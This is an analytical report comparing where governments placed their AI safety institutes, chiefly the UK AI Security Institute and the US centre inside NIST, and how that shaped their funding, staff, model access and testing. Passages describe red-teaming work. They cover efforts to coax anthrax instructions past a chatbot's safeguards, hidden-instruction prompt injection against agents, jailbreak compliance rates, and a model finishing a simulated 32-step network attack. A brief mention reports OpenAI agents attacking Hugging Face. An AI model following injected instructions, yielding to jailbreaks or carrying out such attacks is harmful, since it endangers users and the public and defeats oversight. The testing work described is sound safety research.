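# Where governments put their AI safety institutes, and what that did to their technical capacity

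## What an AI safety institute does and the ways to house one

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises government, usually without the power to regulate. It works mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United Kingdom opened the first such institute in November 2023, and governments in North America, Asia and Europe soon set up their own. Some built a new unit in a ministry, some gave the task to a standards agency or a public research institute, and others funded a research programme or linked existing bodies. The choice determines who employs the staff, what they can earn and who must approve a contract, so it may well affect how soon a government can test a frontier model for itself.

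### From Bletchley to the International Network

OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed governments to set up AI safety institutes. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the responsible minister compared the release to Sputnik and admitted surprise at the pace of progress. The government's companion overview, *AI Safety Institute*, accordingly gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Until then, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), companies had only briefed officials on what their models might do.

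That arrangement began to change at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the European Union joined ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, in a statement on testing. The companies committed to independent tests of their latest models, and the UK government reported that governments shared an ambition to invest in public-sector capacity for such testing. On the summit's second day, Britain turned its four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce into an institute, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU followed. Mohanty and Bharadwaj call this spread the "Bletchley effect".

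The name and purpose of AI safety institutes spread between governments with very little detail about how to design one. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, recalled on its first anniversary that there had been "no playbook" for what an institute should be. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, did not provide one either. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the participants backed safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions", which could cover almost anything a government might set up.

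At Seoul, ten countries and the EU also agreed to link these bodies by signing the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which contains the plan for an international network. The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. Kenya took the last place instead of Germany or Italy, which had both signed at Seoul, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). India and China, which both later claimed an institute of some kind, are not members.

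The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four priorities: research, common testing practices, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. At the network's launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the results of a first joint testing exercise and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound and text.

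A year later the members met in San Diego and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which took over as coordinator, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety". Two national institutes had already dropped the word. The British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as its parent agency, NIST (2025), announced. By October 2026 the US centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

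Members describe the Network's purpose differently. The UK government describes public trust as a condition for adopting AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls for practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It also credits the US centre with founding the Network, although eleven signatories had announced the plan in Seoul six months before the launch.

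### What the institutes do

The usual list of functions comes from Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. Theirs is an early account, written before the Network had met, and it rests mainly on three bodies, those of the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. They found three functions:

- research on the risks of AI systems and on ways to make them safer;
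- standards, from voluntary guidelines to protocols that companies and agencies adopt;
- cooperation, both with other governments and between government, industry and academics.

All three involve technical evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The early British tests asked whether a model could help with a cyber-attack, whether it had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could use to cause harm, whether it could carry out long sequences of actions without a human, and whether users could persuade it to ignore its safeguards. The results inform research, provide measurements for standards, and give institutes findings to exchange.

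Araujo and colleagues also found that practice was uneven. All three institutes had announced work on evaluations, but only the British one had published a significant amount. Japan had said its institute would do no research and development, and Araujo and colleagues expected Japan, Canada and the EU to rely on British and American tests. Some of this is now out of date. The American centre publishes assessments of particular models, and its tasks have shifted from the 2024 list. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, they include evaluating the AI systems of adversaries and guarding against foreign regulation that would burden American technology.

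None of the three had regulatory power. The EU AI Office, which represents Europe in the Network, does. It enforces the EU's AI Act and can compel companies, while the others must persuade them. In September 2024, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the office was not an AI safety institute.

### Six forms of housing

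The plainest way to tell the forms apart is to ask who employs the people who run the tests.

| Form | What the government sets up | Who employs the testers | National case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New unit in a ministry | An organisation with its own leader, budget and hiring, legally part of the ministry | The ministry | United Kingdom |
| Unit inside a host agency | A centre, secretariat or department within an existing public body | The host, sometimes with secondees (people on loan from another employer) | United States, Japan, South Korea |
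| Funded research programme | A budget that pays outside researchers for projects | Mostly the universities and laboratories that receive the money | Canada |
| Network of agencies | A joint programme between existing public bodies | Each agency | France |
| Hub and spoke | A small central office that assigns work to partner institutions | Mostly the partners | India |
| Association of existing laboratories | A common name and forum for laboratories already at work | Each laboratory | China |

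The lower half of the table describes three degrees of central direction. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, the central office decides what the partners should work on. In a network, agencies agree on a shared programme, but each must put its own statutory duties first. An association may have no one who can assign work, which makes it hard to tell which work to attribute to it. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether an early Chinese "AI Safety Network" had contributed anything to the projects on its website or whether the participants would have done the work anyway.

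Real institutes don't fit these categories neatly. Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, which already existed at Nanyang Technological University, so its institute has a host but is hardly a new unit.

"Standalone" is the least precise of the labels. The UK institute comes closest to it, but it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no agency between it and the ministry. Creating it partly meant dividing up work within that department. PublicTechnology's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’* reported that the institute took over the taskforce's research and evaluations, while finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British AI capabilities stayed with the ministry as policy work.

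A new institute can sit inside an old organisation. The Centre for Future Generations counts the American and Japanese institutes among those that governments built from the ground up, while Araujo and colleagues place the same two inside existing agencies, and both descriptions are accurate. It is more useful to ask whether an institute controls its own leadership, budget and hiring than whether it is new, because it can control one of these without the others. The US institute, for example, had its own leader from February 2024, but its money came through NIST, whose funding Congress decides each year.

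Who an institute's officials report to can also change while its legal home stays the same. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials of the US centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers. The report relied on unnamed officials, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had yet commented.

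### What a host gives and what it takes

A host agency lends a new institute its legal personality, the status that allows a body to make contracts and own property in its own name. An institute needs this status to employ people, rent an office or sign a confidentiality agreement with an AI company. Creating a new legal entity can require a law. The host also provides a payroll, premises, purchasing staff and a name that companies and foreign governments already know.

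Some of an institute's advantages come from being part of government, whichever department houses it. Araujo and colleagues judged that government status had probably helped institutes negotiate access to leading models, because companies that refused might face stricter rules later. They thought it might also have given institutes access to sensitive information from other agencies. An association of university laboratories would have a weaker claim to either kind of access.

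In return, the institute must follow its host's rules. Pay scales matter most, because its recruits could work for the companies whose models it tests. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that those companies pay substantially more, and that some institutes have tried joint university appointments, sabbaticals from industry and rotating fellowships to get around this. A cap on the host's headcount can block a hire even when the institute has the money. Information rules determine whether staff may handle a company's unreleased model or a classified intelligence report. The US centre, for example, is tasked with leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, and works with the defence and intelligence agencies to develop evaluation methods and run evaluations.

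The host's mission also influences an institute, though this is harder to see on an organisation chart. A standards agency will tend to prioritise guidelines, a research institute papers, and a regulator enforcement. The Centre for Future Generations thought its host's mission had held back the EU AI Office. More than 104 days after its launch, the office had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. The US institute had hired Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, 74 days into its setup, and the British team had published its first progress report after 81 days.

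The comparison is only suggestive. Singapore also repurposed an existing body, and by the think tank's account it had already red-teamed a frontier model, meaning that testers had tried to provoke harmful behaviour from it. The British team had by far the most generous funding and a prime minister who strongly supported it, which the think tank names as the reason for its speed. Because housing, funding and political backing came together, a count of days cannot separate their effects.

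### Measuring technical capacity

Technical capacity is an institute's ability to test frontier models with its own staff, tools, computing power and access, as distinct from publishing guidance or funding others. No government reports it as a single figure, so this report uses six indicators that can be checked: the institute's opening date, its total and evaluation staff, its annual funding, its computing power, its access to unreleased models, and the evaluations its own staff have carried out.

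Opening dates are hard to compare because governments announce a body, fund it, appoint its head and begin testing at different times. When the Centre for Future Generations measured from funding and announcement instead of from the naming of leaders, the EU AI Office fell a further 40 days behind the United States and 80 behind the United Kingdom. Staff totals can also mislead if they mix testers with policy advisers, event organisers and secondees who will soon return to their employers.

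Institutes' funding can be compared only as annual amounts. Within weeks of each other in 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed British funding as £100 million until 2030, while the Centre for Future Generations described more than £100 million as the initial investment, with a commitment to maintain the yearly funding until 2030. The second reading gives the institute several times as much money as the first.

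Computing power and access to models limit what good staff can do. Testers have to run a model many times, with different prompts and tools, before they can say that it lacks an ability, and each run uses machine time. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which the French institute names time, computing power, access and expertise as the resources that evaluators have to ration. Access matters most for pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. An institute with no legal power to demand this testing depends on voluntary agreements, and a signed agreement does not prove that the developer ever provided a model.

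Two recent pieces of work linked to the US centre show why it matters who did the testing, and on which models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that in October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, along with results for roughly 30 frontier models. The government gained a useful tool, but Scale AI ran those tests. The centre did its own assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, but anyone could already download that model's weights, so the assessment doesn't show whether the centre has access to unreleased systems.

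Published guides are even weaker evidence of technical capacity, because an institute can write one without any chips or any agreement with a developer. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. The advice may be sound, but it does not show which of the ten could carry it out. A joint text can also rely heavily on one contributor. NIST said that the consensus behind this work reflected many of the US centre's own efforts, a claim it has an interest in making. The UK institute confirms that the guide builds on a NIST publication.

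Attendance is even weaker evidence that a country has an institute. Two months before the Network's launch, Australia and South Korea, both founding members, had announced few details of their plans, and neither had opened an institute when it joined.

A short publication list can understate an institute's work, because institutes withhold dangerous details and test some models in confidence. In October 2024, the American institute had not yet published an account of its evaluations, but Araujo and colleagues took Anthropic's announcement of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a sign that the work had begun.

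## A new unit inside a ministry: the United Kingdom

Before it opened, most of the British institute existed as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had built what the UK government described as the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on as chair of the institute, and the taskforce's external advisory board went on to advise it.

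In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's website described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). An earlier page from the institute called it a "startup in government". Both descriptions can be true, because a minister can create a directorate without legislation and give it its own leaders, budget and hiring rules. A later minister can change all of these just as easily.

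### Staff and pay

Early on, the institute reported "over 30" technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100. Both figures exclude its policy, operations and strategy teams, whose members came from the prime minister's office, the national security community, start-ups and large companies.

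The institute's leaders came from the same places as its testers. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Prospective recruits could expect to work for people who knew the field, which few government departments can offer.

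Pay was the harder problem. The government let the institute pay technical specialists outside the normal civil service scales, which narrowed the gap with the companies but didn't close it, so the institute also recruits by offering influence. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the AI Security Institute told applicants that it had "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, and that there was no better place to shape both AI development and government action.

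The institute's location also helped it hire. Google DeepMind and the institute both have their headquarters in London, so a researcher could move from one to the other without relocating. An institute in London with a different kind of host would have had the same advantage, so it is hard to credit the ministry with all of the institute's hiring success.

### Money and computing power

After the initial £100 million, the next large funding settlement came in 2025. An opinion piece in Mint in September 2026 put it at £240 million and the annual budget at about £66 million, and the institute also gives £66 million per financial year. At that rate, £240 million would last just over three and a half years, so it almost certainly covers several years and is not comparable to another institute's annual budget. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated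 Press story, put the American centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British annual figure.

More money followed in the autumn of 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package on 24 October that included protection against AI threats. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association techUK, lists another £120 million for the institute, for which techUK had lobbied. It does not give the number of years covered, so the £120 million cannot yet be added to the £66 million.

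The institute received less than a third of the new money for AI security, which techUK put at more than £415 million. A National AI Biosecurity Initiative received £165 million, including £100 million for a new laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered the initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access. A centre for finding software vulnerabilities received £70 million and a "National Cyber Shield" £60 million. The institute has worked on chemical and biological misuse from the start, but techUK lists the biosecurity initiative separately, so the government appears to be building some new capacity outside the institute.

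According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Budget put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the previous spending review. The £200 million is less than the £240 million that Mint attributes to the institute alone, so the two sums must cover different things. Neither of No. 10's totals measures the institute's budget.

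The institute's computing power came through a separate route. In its founding paper for the institute, the UK government referred to Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer for AI research that it had announced two months earlier and expected to be among the most powerful in Europe built for the purpose. By June 2026 the institute had priority access to computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, over twenty times its annual budget, so it could not have bought such machines itself. A ministry can quickly arrange priority on shared public machines, provided that the government has already paid for them.

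In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The initial funding was more than £15 million, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, British research funders, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects.

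The fund adds little to the institute's technical capacity, because the grantees do the research in their own laboratories, but it shows that a directorate can collect money from foreign governments, charities and companies. One contributor is Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The sums are small beside the institute's own budget, so financial dependence is unlikely, but the institute's relationship with Anthropic is closer than a regulator would usually have with a company it oversees.

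### How the institute tests models

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature published in The Star, describes four specialists trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax in May 2026. Working in an Edwardian government building on Parliament Square, they asked for the ingredients in several ways, and when the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. The testers wanted to know how much effort it takes to get past the chatbot's safeguards. The feature also describes the institute as a model for other countries, and Japan has used it as a benchmark for its own.

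Other tests measure the most a model can do. In the most prominent example, the institute evaluated the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, using a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to the campaign group PauseAI, Mythos was the first model to complete the attack.

A long chain like this is much harder than a set of separate puzzles. If a model had a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, independently of the others and with no second attempts, it would finish all 32 steps in about 19 per cent of runs (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). Real models can retry, so the figure is only an illustration, but it explains why models can do well on short hacking exercises long before they can carry out a whole attack. With a chain, testers can also see how far a failed attempt got, rather than only whether it passed.

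PauseAI wants to halt the development of such models, so it has a reason to stress the result. But techUK, the technology industry's association, described the findings in similar terms. Its *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) says the institute found Mythos substantially more capable in cyber offence than any model it had tested before. Simulated networks are simplified, and finishing one does not prove that a model could break into a company whose security staff are watching for attacks.

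Ministers used the findings quickly. On 15 April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, wrote to warn business leaders that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses that only a few experts could find before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Being inside government is a clear advantage here, because the people who run the tests work for one of the ministers who signed the warning.

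Earlier tests on other models help explain the Mythos result. The institute has tracked the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete without help, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute first found this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to under five months, and it reported that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five months.

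The institute has used the same approach to compare closed models, which only the developer can run, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, abilities like those of Mythos would reach freely available models within about half a year, and agreements with the leading companies would then do little to limit the spread of those abilities.

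These comparisons require years of results from many models, which testers can get only with steady staff, computers and access. An institute that hired contractors for a single evaluation could perhaps repeat the 32-step test, but it would have no earlier measurements of its own to compare with the result.

### Dependence on ministers

The institute's position inside a ministry gives its leaders unusual access to power. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) announced that Leung would divide her time between No. 10 and the institute and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. This gave an expert on testing frontier models a formal route to the head of government without any change in the law.

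The same closeness lets ministers redirect the institute. In 2023 the government wanted it to examine every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, he also narrowed its work. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

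Kyle said the institute's work would not change. He was partly right, since its early tests had already covered most of these threats. The new focus brought it closer to agencies with expertise that a university could not easily reach, including the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute and the Home Office also set up a team on criminal misuse together. Still, a minister removed part of the institute's founding remit with one announcement.

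A change of prime minister brings a different risk. Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, and Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that he would have to balance domestic priorities against a more tense international situation. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had at first seemed "largely peripheral" to him. His government nevertheless gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, and the institute's funding rose that autumn. By then the institute had served prime ministers from both main parties, so its position has so far been more secure than its legal status would suggest.

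Parliament has had more trouble reaching the institute. On 7 September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay is a small matter, but it is consistent with the institute's staff answering to ministers first.

### Access by consent

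In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, a record of parliamentary questions. The institute therefore still needed the companies' agreement for its pre-deployment testing.

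Those agreements have often worked. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. But the same report cited a Financial Times story that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra, but did not address whether Anthropic had withheld the model.

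In October several media outlets reported that the US government had intervened. According to *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, an AFP story in Japan Today, the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with the British institute until American authorities had assessed them. This may explain Anthropic's earlier decision, though AFP did not connect the two. On 12 October Narayan said in a speech that Britain had worked closely with the US government to keep the institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. AFP described this as a reversal of the American position.

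Narayan's statement doesn't rule out a delay for British testers, because the reported request concerned the order of testing. Britain could keep its access "before release" and still have to wait for American testers to finish. If a company has already fixed its release date, each week of waiting gives British testers one week less to test. Narayan also said that the institute had gained access to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google has not released publicly because of safety concerns. That is good evidence of access to Google's models, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

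Technical skill alone did not protect the institute from this dispute. In the same week, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC that most people he knew would name Britain as the leading country in testing AI models. The companies may well value the institute's findings, but the firms behind the most advanced American models must also consider their own government's wishes. Britain's best response was diplomacy between governments, and the institute's place in a ministry helped because a minister could negotiate on its behalf.

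Some critics want Britain to rely less on goodwill. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. In September a letter published by the UK Parliament asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. Legal powers would give the institute a firmer claim to information, but they might reduce the informal cooperation its research depends on. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

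### The directors' letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The prime minister asked them to publish the letter, and it appeared the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee that afternoon. According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

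The letter drew on three years of the institute's own research, but the directors also relied on data from the companies, according to a summary in Inc. Russia (2026). Anthropic reported that its Claude models did most of the work in 26 per cent of its research tasks in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing almost six working days' worth of AI labour each day, compared with about half a day at the start of the year. The directors acknowledged that many such figures rested on the developers' own estimates. Checking them would require seeing work inside the companies, which the institute has no right to inspect.

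The directors also warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Pre-deployment testing, the institute's main form of access, could then come too late or not at all. Within weeks, the institute planned to publish draft standards on monitoring advanced models, making automated research transparent and managing risk. Because the standards would be voluntary, they would not change the institute's legal position.

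Neither Inc. Russia nor Reuters reported any request in the letter for more money, staff or legal powers, or for a different place in government. The institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT on the day the letter appeared, but the ministry itself may have changed. Earlier that month, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* included a statement by the AI minister and listed a "Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade" as a publisher alongside the Cabinet Office. If that department has absorbed DSIT, the institute has moved to a new ministry and its website was out of date.

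The letter did affect the government's priorities. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week, thought it took the letter and a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and independent model evaluations to AI companies. Both will require work from the same testers who examine new models before release.

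## A centre inside the national standards agency: the United States

The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST maintains the country's reference standards for quantities such as time and mass, and writes voluntary technical guidelines. In January 2023 it published a framework for managing the risks of AI, and that October President Joe Biden ordered it to write guidelines for testing AI models. NIST was therefore the obvious home for the institute that the administration announced days later. The choice probably saved time too, because the department could open a centre inside NIST on its own authority, while a separate agency would have needed an act of Congress.

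### What NIST offered

NIST cannot fine a company or block a product, so developers can show it an unfinished model without handing evidence to their regulator, which makes it easier for them to cooperate. NIST had also long run consortia, in which companies, universities and non-profits work together on a technical problem. The institute set one up early in 2024, and it had more than 280 member organisations by that December, according to EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, an anonymously written wiki. Members can comment on draft guidelines and compare methods, but they don't have to share their models, so the centre needed separate agreements for testing.

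Being part of NIST also helped the centre because federal laboratories can sign cooperative research and development agreements, which let public and private researchers work together without a purchasing contract. NIST announced one between the centre and OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods might one day allow testing that keeps both the developer's model and the testers' questions private.

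Some of the centre's work draws on its host's expertise. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for federal agencies, measure how well AI tools perform in government offices. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) lists guidelines for assessing tools before agencies adopt them and methods for checking them afterwards. This is useful work for a standards agency, but it takes time from a small team that also has to test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

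### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period, frontier models became far more capable. A $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, brought the 2026 total to about $15 million, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July.

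The loan helps explain why estimates of the funding gap differ. Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the American figure, while *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts it at eight times.

A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would write the centre into law for the first time. The House science committee unanimously approved it in June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to vote the money separately. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributed the $20 million figure to a ceiling that the House Committee on Appropriations places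 on such bills.

More money would solve only part of the hiring problem. The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than a leading AI company pays an experienced researcher. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the committee in July that he wanted the centre to recruit testing experts for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. Obernolte's bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too, because nobody yet knew the right number.

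The centre is small, with estimates of its staff running from about 30 to about 60. Transformer reports only that the UK institute had more than three times as many people in July 2026. That implies roughly 30 American staff if the comparison is with Britain's 100 or so technical specialists, and more if it also includes Britain's policy and operations teams. Departures will have changed the total between counts. The low estimates may also include only testers and the high ones everyone at the centre, so the low figure is the safer guide to technical capacity.

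Transformer reported that many regard the centre's technical talent as among the best in Washington. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, was still its head of AI safety in July.

### The change of government in 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The institute had no part in that month's AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

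Job cuts at NIST then threatened the institute. The administration ordered agencies across the government to dismiss probationary employees, who have usually joined recently and lack full job protection, and NIST dismissed dozens. As part of NIST, the institute had to follow the same personnel orders, and it was at greater risk than the older laboratories because it was barely a year old and its staff were largely recent hires.

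In late May Axios reported that the Commerce Department planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and keep its duties largely the same. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change on 3 June, the new name no longer included "safety". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation in the name of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

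The Commerce Department kept the centre inside NIST and left it much of its earlier work. Its new mission was to serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The UK institute had narrowed its work to similar threats four months earlier, but the American centre was also to search adversaries' models for hidden backdoors and covert foreign influence. Of the centre's five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March 2026, three concerned the spread of AI through the economy, foreign adoption of American AI and competition with China. The other two were the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries.

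Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it had carried on testing frontier models as it had since the Biden administration. Scott Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, was therefore right that the institute had been "repurposed" in less than two years, but went too far in also calling it "dismantled". Being part of NIST probably helped the testing continue, because the administration could rename a small unit of a large agency and give it new orders without closing it and losing its testers.

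### Agreements and evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first voluntary testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, and later that year the American and British institutes carried out a joint pre-deployment test. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the new agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan.

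Under the 2026 agreements, government testers can examine a model before and after its release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses. Some testing can take place in classified settings, with specialists from other agencies.

By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its published assessments include several of Chinese models that anyone can download. One, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that the centre had helped to build. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

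The centre also tested how easily an attacker could take control of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. The testers gave each agent a routine job and hid malicious instructions in the material it had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than those running on the American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

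These results show that the centre could design tests, run them on many models and compare the outcomes. But outsiders could not repeat the private tests, and the findings suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI. The centre has continued this work, evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

The centre's other findings have become harder to see. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported that testing was continuing in July, so the agreements probably survived. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, was either one of the last to appear or an exception. On 13 August the Democratic congressman Khanna asked Lutnick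 why the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

The centre seems to have stopped publishing test results, which are the best public evidence of what its staff can do. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that is a little too broad, because by the middle of that month the centre had issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

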